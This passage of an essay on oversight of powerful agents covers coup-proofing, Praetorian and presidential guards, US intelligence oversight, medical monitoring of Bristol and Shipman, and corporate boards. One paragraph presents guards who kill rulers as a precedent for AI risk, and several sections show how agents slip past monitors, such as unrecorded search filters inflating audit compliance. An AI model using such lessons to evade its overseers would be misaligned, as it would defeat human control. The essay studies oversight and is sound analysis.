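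Counterbalancing does seem to work once a coup has begun. De Bruin reports in *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who use it. Wavering officers have a reason to stay out if they expect a rival force to fight. But in her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), she finds little sign that counterbalancing deters attempts. Creating a new force can even provoke an attempt, because officers see the force as a threat to their position.

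A coup that meets armed resistance can also become a civil war. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, who had taken power in a 1989 coup, built up a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from the army. In 2019 its commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, joined the army in removing him. The two forces have fought each other since April 2023. The war has killed tens of thousands of people, according to Modern Ghana, and over 15 million have fled their homes, according to UNDP. In Guinea-Bissau, the National Guard and the Presidential Guard fought each other in 2023. The president dissolved parliament afterwards, and senior officers deposed him two years later.

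Coup-proofing also makes an army worse at fighting. To fight well, soldiers need to train together, share information and act without waiting for orders from the capital, all of which would also help them organise a coup. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examines this trade-off in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Saddam was promoting officers for loyalty, restricting their training and keeping tight control of their decisions. His army fought poorly despite having better equipment. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed these controls for some units, which won a series of battles in 1988.

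Better officers do not explain all of the improvement, because Iran was exhausted by 1988 and Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale. But Talmadge found a similar difference within South Vietnam's army, where one division with more capable commanders and more freedom fought much better than most of the others. After the war, Saddam went back to guarding against his own officers. He stayed in power for 24 years in total, until a foreign army removed him.

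### When the protector is the threat

Carlier and Davidson suggested that people who want a precedent for the dangers of AI should study military security as well as employment. Guards have killed national leaders, and Carlier and Davidson thought such cases were closer to many AI risk scenarios than the usual models of agency were. An employer can reduce the harm a manager might do by giving him less money to handle, but a bodyguard is useless to a ruler unless he is armed and close to her. He doesn't have to be stronger than the army, because he can attack her before it arrives.

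Rome's emperors had this problem with the Praetorian Guard. Augustus, who founded it, kept most of its men outside the city. Under his successor Tiberius, the guard's commander Sejanus brought them together in a single camp on the edge of Rome. In 41 CE, officers of the guard murdered the emperor Caligula, and its soldiers proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor. Claudius gave each of them 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay.

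This was a very large agency rent, and the guard came to expect it. Galba refused to pay what his supporters had promised, and guardsmen killed him in January 69. In 193 they killed Pertinax after less than three months and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. The legions on the frontiers were far stronger than the guard but weeks away. One of their generals, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome, dismissed the entire guard and replaced it with men from his own legions. In 217 the new guard's commander, Macrinus, arranged the murder of Severus's son, the emperor Caracalla, and took his place.

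The guard also protected emperors for decades at a time, so we cannot infer its failure rate from these murders. They show that replacing the soldiers was not enough, because the next commander had the same opportunity. By contrast, Caligula's second bodyguard, which he had recruited from Germanic tribes, killed several people in revenge when it learned of his death. These men were foreigners with no candidate of their own for the throne and poor prospects under anyone else. The English socage rule followed a similar principle by placing a child with a relative who could not inherit.

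In March 2021, Niger's presidential guard stopped an attempted coup two days before Mohamed Bazoum took office as president. On 26 July 2023, members of the same guard detained him, and their commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, made himself ruler. The rest of the army could probably have defeated the guard, but it held Bazoum, and an attack might have killed him. The army's leaders declared their support for the coup the next day and said they wanted to prevent fighting between the forces.

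Bazoum was reportedly planning to dismiss Tchiani. Idi Amin likewise overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971, when Obote was trying to remove him from command. Dismissing an armed agent works only if he does not expect it or if other armed people will enforce it.

Tchiani now faces the guardianship dilemma himself. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou writes in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) that Tchiani extended his rule until at least 2030 and gave sensitive posts to officers with personal ties to him, while the insurgency worsened. In 2025, soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. On 29 August 2026, soldiers, including some from the front line in the south-west, fought Tchiani's forces in the capital for several hours before the government regained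 control.

Coup attempts are common under military rule. Military governments account for about 6% of all country-years but more than a fifth of coups, under the regime classification of Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. *Appendix C* suggests this is because a junta can hardly underfund the army that keeps it in power. The junta can purge officers it distrusts, but some have too many loyal followers to be removed safely.

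## Spy agencies watched by legislators and judges

Intelligence agencies hide most of their work, even from the rest of the government, and teach their officers to deceive. This makes it hard for Congress to find out what American agencies have done. Armies are easier to observe because they train in the open and outsiders can count their tanks. But American intelligence agencies have no troops that could hold the capital, so Congress can cut their budgets without fearing a coup.

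Congress created the CIA in 1947 and for nearly thirty years barely tried to find out what the agency was doing. A few senior legislators supervised it informally, and one of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, admitted in 1956 that there were things about its work he would rather not know.

In December 1974, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. The Senate appointed a committee under Frank Church, which investigated the agencies in 1975 and 1976. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and secretly opened more than 200,000 letters. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained copies of millions of telegrams. The FBI, which hunts foreign spies as well as criminals, had tried to break up lawful political groups. It had also sent Martin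 Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

### The new overseers

Over the next fifteen years, Congress set up most of the present system:

| Overseer | What it can examine | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees of the Senate (1976) and House (1977) | Secret programmes and budgets, which the agencies must tell them about | Hold hearings, demand documents, withhold money | Members may not tell the public what they learn |
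| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (1978) | The government's written applications | Refuse surveillance or attach conditions | It usually hears only the government |
| Inspectors general at the Justice Department (1988) and the CIA (1989) | Files and staff inside the agency | Report to the agency's head and to Congress | They cannot punish anyone, and the president can dismiss them |

The court depends heavily on an FBI agent's account. Suppose the FBI wants to tap the phone of an American it suspects of working for Russia. The agent sets out the evidence and checks each statement against the file. Lawyers at the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, draft an application, and a senior official approves it. One of the court's 11 judges then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is working for a foreign power.

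Nobody speaks for the target at the surveillance court's hearings. Police wiretaps also begin with a one-sided hearing, but a defendant can challenge the wiretap in court afterwards. In *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, his Senate testimony as the Justice Department's inspector general, Horowitz (2019) explained that the surveillance court's orders had not faced such challenges.

Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in 2013 that over three months about a quarter of applications had changed substantially in response to the court's questions. Both may have a point, because a judge can spot a weak argument but cannot easily tell when an application omits a fact. Aviation regulators who rely on a manufacturer's engineers face the same difficulty.

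### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to watch an agency. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for wrongdoing by examining a sample of the agency's work itself. With a "fire alarm", it gives outsiders a way to complain, such as the right to see documents or to sue, and acts when they do. If an environmental agency lets a factory poison a river, the people who fish there will notice, and their complaint will alert Congress with almost no work on its part. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who seem to neglect oversight may be sensibly relying on alarms.

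Scholars disagreed about how much control Congress kept when it delegated power to expert officials. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expected these officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating power to them amounted to giving it away, and another that assumed oversight was enough to prevent this. Legislators' control depends largely on whether they have an informant besides the official.

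Most of these informants cannot speak up because the surveillance is secret. People cannot complain about surveillance they don't know about, and they seldom find out, according to a post in Techdirt's *section 702* collection. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that the government would intercept their messages. Agency employees can still raise an alarm, but they risk prison if they take secrets to the press.

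Even a legislator who knows about a secret programme may be unable to correct false testimony about it in public. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could not say so publicly because the programme was classified.

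Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the bulk collection through the press three months later. In 2015 Congress ended it and told the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers to advise it on new legal questions. Wyden's committee had known about the programme for years, but Congress changed the law only after the public learned of it.

### The CIA searches its investigators' files

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and tortured some of them. For years it briefed only a few members of Congress on its methods. In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. By 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee had expanded its inquiry about the tapes into a study of the whole programme.

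The CIA let Senate investigators read its documents only on a computer network that it had installed in one of its own buildings. The investigators had a separate drive, but the CIA owned the equipment.

By January 2014, CIA officials suspected that the Senate committee's staff had obtained an internal review that the agency had not meant to give them. Agency employees searched the staff's side of the network, and the director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders about the search. After the leaders protested, the CIA reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, according to PBS. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said that the CIA lawyer who reported the staff had once been chief lawyer for the unit that ran the detention programme. When she publicly accused the CIA that March, Brennan replied that "nothing could be further from the truth" (quoted in emptywheel,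 2014).

The CIA's own inspector general, David Buckley, contradicted Brennan. According to CIA OIG's *Summary of Report* (2014), two lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly entered the Senate staff's drive or caused others to do so. The accusation against the staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan had ordered a halt, but the agency's security office did not know about his order and went on to search the staff's emails. The three computer specialists were not candid with Buckley's investigators.

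Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side, and a board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment. A critic quoted by emptywheel (2015) considered the board the first test of the CIA's promised disciplinary reforms, and concluded that the reforms had no effect. But the search didn't stop the Senate's study. The committee published a 500-page summary in December 2014, and a year later Congress restricted government interrogators to methods in an Army manual.

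The committee prevailed with the help of people the CIA's director did not fully control. Buckley could report to Congress as well as to Brennan, and Feinstein could speak in the Senate without fear of prosecution. But the committee first learned of the search from Brennan. If he had not told them, the staff would have had no obvious way to check who was reading their files.

### Seventeen errors in four applications

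In October 2016 the FBI obtained a court order to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court renewed it three times. Horowitz reports that FBI lawyers had considered the evidence a "close call" in August. In September, agents received reports on Page from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer doing research paid for by Trump's political opponents. These reports persuaded the FBI and the Justice Department to apply for the order.

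Horowitz found 7 significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last. In January 2017, Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on the reports, but the agents did not tell the Justice Department's lawyers, so the court renewed the order without knowing. The agents also left out that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, including his contact with one officer that the FBI treated as suspicious.

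The FBI's accuracy check should have caught some of this. But the check compares each statement in an application with the file, which does little to reveal omissions, and the agents did not do it properly. Horowitz found no evidence that they intended to mislead the court, but he found their explanations unsatisfactory. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* recounts that an FBI lawyer who altered an email later pleaded guilty.

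None of this came from the judges. The Washington Post revealed the surveillance in April 2017, and in February 2018 Republicans on the House intelligence committee published a memo attacking the applications, which the committee's Democrats disputed. Horowitz opened his review the following month, and his staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. He could examine four applications this closely because half of Congress was demanding answers, but an ordinary target has no political party to press his case.

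Horowitz then examined 29 other applications to see whether Page's case was exceptional. The FBI could not produce the supporting file for four of them, and he reported apparent errors in all the other 25. The Justice Department, which was judging its own applications, told the court in 2020 that only two of the errors in the 29 applications were material and that neither invalidated an order. If that is right, carelessness was common but errors as serious as those in Page's case were rare.

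The court ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent a repeat, and the FBI revised its forms to make agents disclose evidence that weakens their case. The Justice Department conceded that the last two orders against Page lacked a sufficient basis. In 2024 Congress restricted the use of political opposition research in applications.

### How well the limits have held

Defenders of the system point out that investigators since the 1970s have found nothing on the scale of the FBI's old campaign against political groups or the CIA's opening of mail. Judges had approved many of the programmes that Snowden revealed, and the intelligence committees knew about them, so the argument over them was mostly about what the law should allow. Horowitz's review supports the defenders in one respect, since he found no evidence of political bias in the FBI's decision to open the investigation that led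 to the surveillance of Page.

The law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that lawyers, inspectors, judges and journalists had restrained the presidency after 2001 more than most people realised. He had seen this himself in 2004, when he and other senior Justice Department officials refused to approve part of a secret surveillance programme and prepared to resign, and President George W. Bush changed the programme.

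But that programme had by then run for more than two years without the warrants that the 1978 law required. The New York Times exposed it in 2005, and in 2008 Congress passed a law authorising such surveillance (Berger, 2026, *These Democrats Are Helping Trump Renew His Spying Powers*). Agencies have therefore stayed within the legal limits partly because Congress widened those limits.

The 2008 law, known as Section 702, lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an order for each target. When a target and an American write to each other, their messages enter a database that the FBI can search for a particular American without a warrant. Locke Step notes that in an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

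These numbers are large, but an improper search usually does less harm than a campaign to destroy someone's life. The rules also became stricter in 2024, when the law began requiring FBI staff to get approval for each search for an American, justify it in writing and keep a record. Official counts of such searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of the searches in the year to April 2025 complied with the rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. He still could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past", and he found its audit office understaffed.

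### The secret ruling of March 2026

Those figures cover only the searches that the FBI recorded. According to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați* (2026), the Justice Department told the surveillance court in February 2025 that a filter in the FBI's software had run searches that nobody had properly counted. Analysts could use the filter to pick out the people communicating with a target and open their messages. The FBI switched it off in March 2025 and brought it back after changes.

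On 17 March 2026 the court issued a secret ruling on a wider group of filters. IBTimes UK, citing Wired and the New York Times, reports that analysts had used them to reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications and records. The court held that narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to a search for that person, and ordered the government to rebuild the filters. It also authorised another year of collection.

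Suppose, for illustration, that FBI staff record 10,000 searches, of which 9,890 follow the rules, and make another 2,000 with a filter that records nothing. An auditor who checks every recorded search will correctly report 98.9% compliance, but if none of the filtered searches had approval, the true figure is about 82%. Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance at 98.9% and did not mention the filters. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of hiding its misuse of the programme.

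The defenders can point out that the Justice Department reported the first filter itself. Its lawyers appear before the same judges year after year, so they have good reason to disclose a problem before someone else does. But the court could not have found an unrecorded search by reading the records, and it still depends on the government to describe how the rebuilt filters work.

Meanwhile, other overseers had become weaker. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, though not Horowitz. That month he also removed the Democratic members of an independent board that reviews surveillance programmes, which left it without a quorum.

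In June 2026, Wyden (2026) told his fellow senators that the ruling described serious abuses, but he again could not reveal the details publicly, so he put them in a classified letter for senators to read at the Senate's security office. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the intelligence committee had asked the administration to publish the ruling by 15 May, but it did not. The administration then missed the legal deadline of 13 September. The Justice Department has appealed against the ruling.

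Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, which gave Congress another way to constrain the agencies. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, largely because Democrats objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, and the law lapsed the next day. But the court's March order allows collection to continue until March 2027. In November the new director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* By then, senior Democrats on both intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress met in January.

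## Doctors whose patients cannot judge the treatment

The CIA kept its overseers ignorant by keeping its files secret, but a patient can read her entire medical record and still not know whether she needed the operation.

Economists call such a service a credence good. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter contrast it with search goods such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and experience goods such as wine, which they can judge once they drink it. The buyer of a credence good may never find out whether it was what she needed. If a filled tooth gives no trouble for ten years, the filling may have saved it, or the tooth may have been sound all along. A dishonest dentist can therefore treat too much or too little, or bill for work he has not done.

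### Trust in place of inspection

The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) gives the classic explanation of how medicine copes with patients' inability to judge their treatment. Recovery is unpredictable, so a bad result does not prove that the treatment was bad, and most people are seriously ill too rarely to learn from experience. In theory, insurance could solve the problem by letting patients pay only if the treatment helped, since they would then have no reason to mind that the doctor knew more than they did. But nobody sells such insurance, so patients look for other assurance that the doctor is using his knowledge on their behalf.

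Professional norms give patients some protection. The American doctors Arrow described rarely advertised or competed on price, and people expected them to give advice without regard to their own financial interests. A doctor who haggled over his fee would have given patients reason to suspect that money influenced his advice too. Licensing also protects patients, by excluding anyone without a minimum of training. The state could instead certify good doctors and let others practise as well, or it could leave patients to choose for themselves, but Arrow thought the public would find this last option intolerable.

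He also noticed that these arrangements depend on how large both sides believe the gap is. He suggests that at some point in the past, doctors may not have known much more than their patients. Patients' trust in a profession is therefore weak evidence of its competence.

Legislators can't judge an operation any better than patients can, so they have largely left doctors to police one another, as they long did with auditors. This narrows the capability gap between overseers and overseen, but the overseers then belong to the profession they oversee.

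### What protects a patient

A doctor must complete approved training and pass examinations to get a licence, which the licensing body can later withdraw. Arrow credits another economist, Reuben Kessel, with the objection that a licence guarantees training but not continued good performance as medicine changes.

Once a doctor is in practice, colleagues are the most likely to notice poor work. In peer review, hospital doctors examine deaths and complications among one another's patients, and they can restrict what a colleague is allowed to do. But they rely on one another for referrals and goodwill. In a survey of American doctors that Catherine DesRoches and colleagues published in 2010, a third of those who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague had not reported that person.

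The threat of a malpractice suit gives doctors a reason to be careful, but a patient who cannot judge the treatment may not realise that negligence injured her. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records from New York in 1984, estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Patients can also ask a rival expert for a second opinion, and published death rates let people with no medical skill compare surgeons by their results.

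Critics see self-regulation as a way for doctors to protect their incomes. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets argued in 1945 that American doctors earned more because the profession restricted entry. Kessel thought that doctors who charged rich patients more than poor ones were acting like a collective monopoly, and that organised medicine had fought prepaid health plans to protect its profits.

Arrow was not convinced, because he thought doctors could have brought in more money by raising their fees, and a monopolist out for maximum profit would already have done so. He accepted that existing doctors gain from restricted entry, but he doubted that the public would have supported it for their sake. Both sides may be right, since a rule that protects patients from quacks can also earn doctors an agency rent.

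### One patient and 180 dentists

Arrow had little direct evidence of how often doctors abuse their position. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) measured this among dentists by sending one man in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had slight decay in the enamel between two teeth, which Swiss guidelines say dentists should not fill. Four dentists who advised on the study each examined him and agreed that he did not need a filling. He took the same X-ray to every visit, asked for a diagnosis and, if the dentist suggested treatment, asked the price.

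Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. They each proposed between one and six, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550). Together they named at least 13 different teeth.

Less busy dentists were more likely to recommend fillings. Those who recommended them could offer a first appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. This fits the idea that they recommended treatment because they had free appointments, although patients may also have been avoiding bad dentists. The number of competing dentists nearby made no significant difference.

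On half the visits, the man mentioned that he had also sent his X-ray to a website where other dentists gave free advice. This barely lowered the rate of unnecessary recommendations, which was 27% on those visits and 29% on the others. His clothes seemed to matter more. On visits where he did not mention the website, 38% of dentists recommended fillings when he looked like a student and 20% when he wore an expensive suit and watch.

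Some of the 50 dentists may have misread the X-ray. The advisers thought the case too simple for many such mistakes, and mistakes alone would not explain why the patient's clothes mattered, but Gottschalk and colleagues cannot rule them out. They also can't say how often dentists neglect necessary treatment, because it would have been unethical to send out a patient who needed treatment and might not get it.

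Patients can save money by actually getting a second opinion. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients need a filling and that their dentists always tell them so. About 20 of the other 70 will also be told they need one. A second dentist who judges independently would tell about 14 of those 20 that they don't. This saves an average of about 150 francs for each of the 50 patients who were told to have a filling, while a check-up costs about 93 francs. By the same calculation, a second opinion costs more than it saves if more than 47% of patients need the filling.

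Still, 72% of the dentists recommended no filling to a stranger who would have paid for it himself and probably never learned that he didn't need it. Dentists who recommended one faced little risk of a sanction. Some of those who didn't may have hoped to keep him as a patient, but professional conscience was probably a large part of the reason.

### When the patient is a doctor

Another way to measure how much ignorance harms patients is to compare them with patients who are doctors themselves. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) studied first births in California between 1996 and 2005. They compared 3,286 mothers who were doctors with mothers who were not, in families where at least one parent had a college degree.

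In most of the hospitals, obstetricians earned a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, and the operation usually took them less time. About 29% of the mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean. After adjustment for age, medical risks and other differences, the rate for mothers who were doctors was 2.1 percentage points lower. The whole difference came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun, when the guidelines are often vague and there is no time to consult anyone.

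About 15% of births took place in hospitals owned by a health insurer, which paid most of its doctors a salary and bore the cost of surgery itself. Mothers who were not doctors had fewer caesareans there than in other hospitals, with an unadjusted rate of 26%. The adjusted rate for mothers who were doctors was about the same in both kinds of hospital. Financial incentives therefore seem to have mainly affected patients who could not judge the advice.

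The doctors and their babies also had fewer complications, so avoiding surgery does not appear to have harmed them. The doctors may have chosen better hospitals, but comparing mothers within the same hospital reduces the difference only to 1.7 points. The doctors may also differ from other mothers in ways the records do not show.

Two extra caesareans per hundred births is a much smaller agency loss than the Swiss figure suggests, but the two studies measured different things. The Swiss study compared dentists' advice with a clear guideline. Johnson and Rehavi compared patients who were doctors with patients who were not. Even a doctor in labour has to rely on her obstetrician, so their estimate leaves out any unnecessary surgery that both groups received.

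### Children's heart surgery in Bristol

Too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, noticed that operations took longer than he was used to and that more children died. He wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, in 1990, and later collected figures on the deaths. One of the two surgeons, James Wisheart, became the hospital's medical director, so a complaint about the surgeons could go to one of them.

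In January 1995, senior staff met to discuss whether the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, should perform a difficult operation on a toddler, Joshua Loveday. Bolsin objected, but the operation went ahead and the boy died. The hospital then called in outside experts. In 1998 the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, struck off Wisheart and Roylance, who was also a doctor, and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years. By then Bolsin had moved to Australia because, he said, he could not find another job in Britain.

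For the public inquiry, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (1999) compared Bristol with other specialist centres, using data from 1984 to 1995. The inquiry concluded in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies under the age of one died at Bristol than would have died at a typical centre. The death rate for babies this age was about twice that at other centres, and sicker patients could not explain so large a difference.

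Much of this information already existed. Hospitals sent their death figures to a national register of heart surgery every year, but nobody had a clear duty to act on them. Other surgeons could have judged the work if anyone with authority had asked them.

Marc de Leval, a surgeon in London, behaved very differently at around the same time. After a long series of successes with the operation that Joshua Loveday later underwent, he had a run of failures. He analysed his own figures, retrained with a colleague who had better results, and published the episode in 1994, though no parent could have made him do any of this.

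### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, who killed patients, most of them elderly women, by injecting them with diamorphine (medical heroin). A jury convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000. A public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later identified 215 victims between 1975 and 1998 and suspected there were more.

Shipman could escape notice without unusual medical skill because relatives trusted him and, as the patient's own doctor, he could certify the cause of death himself. Cremation required a second doctor's signature, but the second doctor usually accepted his account. In 1976 a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to feed his addiction to pethidine, a painkiller. Despite this early warning, the GMC let him go on practising.

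In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring practice, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated superficially and dropped the case, and he killed three more people. He had forged the will of one of them, Kathleen Grundy, to leave himself her estate, and the police caught him after her daughter, a solicitor, saw that the will was fake.

### How soon the figures could have raised an alarm

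In 2003 Spiegelhalter and three colleagues asked when routine statistics could have exposed both cases. They used a test developed to inspect wartime supplies. The test keeps a running score that rises with each death and falls with each survival, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit.

Suppose an operation normally kills one patient in ten, and the test is designed to detect a surgeon whose patients have twice the usual odds of dying. Each death then adds about 0.60 to the score and each survival subtracts about 0.10. In an operation that normally kills half the patients, a death adds only 0.29, so surgeons are not penalised for taking on hard cases. If the designers accept a 1% risk of accusing a normal surgeon and a 1% risk of missing a bad one, the limit is about 4.6. A surgeon with double the odds would reach it after an average of roughly 150 of the safer operations. By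 then about 27 patients would have died, compared with 15 under a normal surgeon.

Spiegelhalter and his colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the national register's figures for 1991 were available, well before Joshua Loveday's operation. For Shipman, it could have done so in 1985 or in 1997, depending on which records they used and whom they compared him with. An alarm in 1985 would have come before most of his 215 victims died, whereas one in 1997 would have come after most of the deaths.

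The range is so wide because a family doctor's patients die for many reasons. At the national death rate of 1.1% a year, about 40 of the 3,600 patients in Shipman's practice would have died in a normal year. A test that allowed generously for chance could have missed another 18 deaths a year, and would still have flagged about 45 of England's 9,000 practices annually by chance alone. *Could maths have caught Shipman*, in Plus, describes another analysis, in which he had around 10 excess deaths a year in the early 1990s. This gave him a score of 1.7, which about one ordinary doctor in 22 would exceed by chance. By 1998, he had nearly 40 excess deaths and a score of 6.6, which would almost never occur by chance.

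Even a correct alarm only shows the overseer where to look. *Bristol, Shipman, and clinical governance*, by Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, applies a chart from factory management to both cases. The chart separates the ordinary variation in any process from variation that has a special cause, but someone still has to find the cause. For example, a doctor who looks after several nursing homes will have a high death rate for innocent reasons. Reynolds, the one person who raised the alarm about Shipman in time to save lives, was let down by the police investigation that followed, so an alarm in 1985 would have needed more competent police.

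Surgery is easier to monitor, because the operation is a clear event and doctors record how ill the patient was beforehand. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* tried a similar test on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The system raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's own reports had identified five cases of high mortality at two hospitals. Adjusting for patients' risk matters. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* studied 27 New York hospitals over ten years and found 16 cases of unusual mortality after adjustment. Unadjusted death rates identified only 10 of those and flagged four others.

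### Checks since Bristol and Shipman

The Shipman inquiry criticised the General Medical Council (GMC) for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety. Doctors then elected most of the council's members. Since 2009 they have elected none, and half of the members have come from outside medicine. In 2008 the GMC also lowered the standard of proof in disciplinary cases from near certainty to more likely than not.

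Since December 2012, British doctors have also had to revalidate, normally every five years, to keep their licence. Each doctor has an annual appraisal that draws on records of their work and comments from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor then recommends whether the GMC should renew the licence. At least on paper, this answers Kessel's objection that a licence guarantees only past training.

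There is little evidence that revalidation works. In a large evaluation for the GMC, most doctors said their latest appraisal had not changed how they practised. Nearly every doctor entered the scheme within a few years, so researchers had no good comparison group, and nobody seems to have shown that revalidation reduced harm to patients. It might not have caught Shipman, whose patients liked him.

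The record of outcome monitoring is better. Paul Aylin and colleagues reported in 2004 that the death rate for babies who had open-heart surgery in Bristol fell from 29% in the early 1990s to 3% around 2000, while the rate for England as a whole fell from 12% to 4%. Surgical techniques were improving anyway and Bristol had appointed a new surgeon, so monitoring cannot explain the whole fall, but Bristol's improvement was much larger than the national one.

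Publishing results can also tempt surgeons to refuse the sickest patients. In 2003 David Dranove and colleagues found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass surgery, surgeons operated on healthier patients and the sickest patients did worse. A later study of hospitals in north-west England found that death rates fell after results were published, and found no sign that surgeons were avoiding risky cases. The English surgeons may have had more trust that the published rates were properly adjusted for how sick their patients were, or the study may have missed patients who were never referred for surgery.

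False alarms also do harm. In March 2013 the National Health Service (NHS) suspended children's heart surgery in Leeds because early figures suggested a high death rate. The figures were incomplete, and operations resumed within two weeks. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012), written partly by staff from England's healthcare regulator, distinguishes between using such data to rate hospitals, to decide which to inspect, and to watch for a sudden change. An error does less damage if it leads only to an inspection.

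Overseers cannot detect unnecessary operations from death rates if the patients survive. Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in the English Midlands, told healthy people that they had cancer or were at risk of it and operated on them. NHS colleagues raised concerns about his surgery in 2003, two years after the Bristol inquiry reported, but he went on operating until 2011. In 2017 a jury convicted him of wounding ten patients.

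The reform that most directly addresses Shipman's method came much later. Since September 2024, an independent senior doctor called a medical examiner has had to review every death in England and Wales that a coroner does not investigate. A family doctor can no longer certify a cause of death without someone else checking it.

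## Company boards and auditors at Enron and OpenAI

Unlike most patients, company directors usually understand the work they oversee, and they can dismiss the person doing it. They act for the shareholders, who own the company but rarely run it. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described this separation of ownership and control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They estimated that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside banking, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them.

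A small shareholder has little reason to watch the managers. Suppose she owns a thousandth of a company and could raise its value by $1 million if she spent $10,000 on investigating them. Her own shares would gain only $1,000, so she leaves the work to the other shareholders, who make the same calculation.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the cost of hiring an agent into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restricting the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee his good conduct. The residual loss is the harm from decisions that still depart from the principal's interest.

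Suppose a founder would like a company jet that costs $1 million and is worth $600,000 to him. While he owns the whole company, he doesn't buy the jet. Once he has sold 80% of the shares, it costs him only $200,000, so he buys it. But investors who foresee this will pay $800,000 less for their shares. The founder therefore bears the full cost of the jet, and ends up $400,000 worse off than if he could have convinced them that he wouldn't buy it.

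The founder would therefore gladly pay an auditor $100,000 to reassure investors. That fee is a bonding cost, and any smaller luxury that the auditor misses adds to the residual loss. Jensen and Meckling use this reasoning to explain why managers would hire auditors even if no law required it. The reasoning assumes that investors know roughly what the founder is likely to do with their money.

### Seven checks on executives

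According to Fama and Jensen (1983), organisations cope with the separation of ownership and control by dividing up each decision. Some people propose it and carry it out, while others approve it and monitor the results. In a large company, the executives might propose a merger and the board would decide whether to allow it. Six other checks support the board, and all seven have weaknesses that an executive can exploit:

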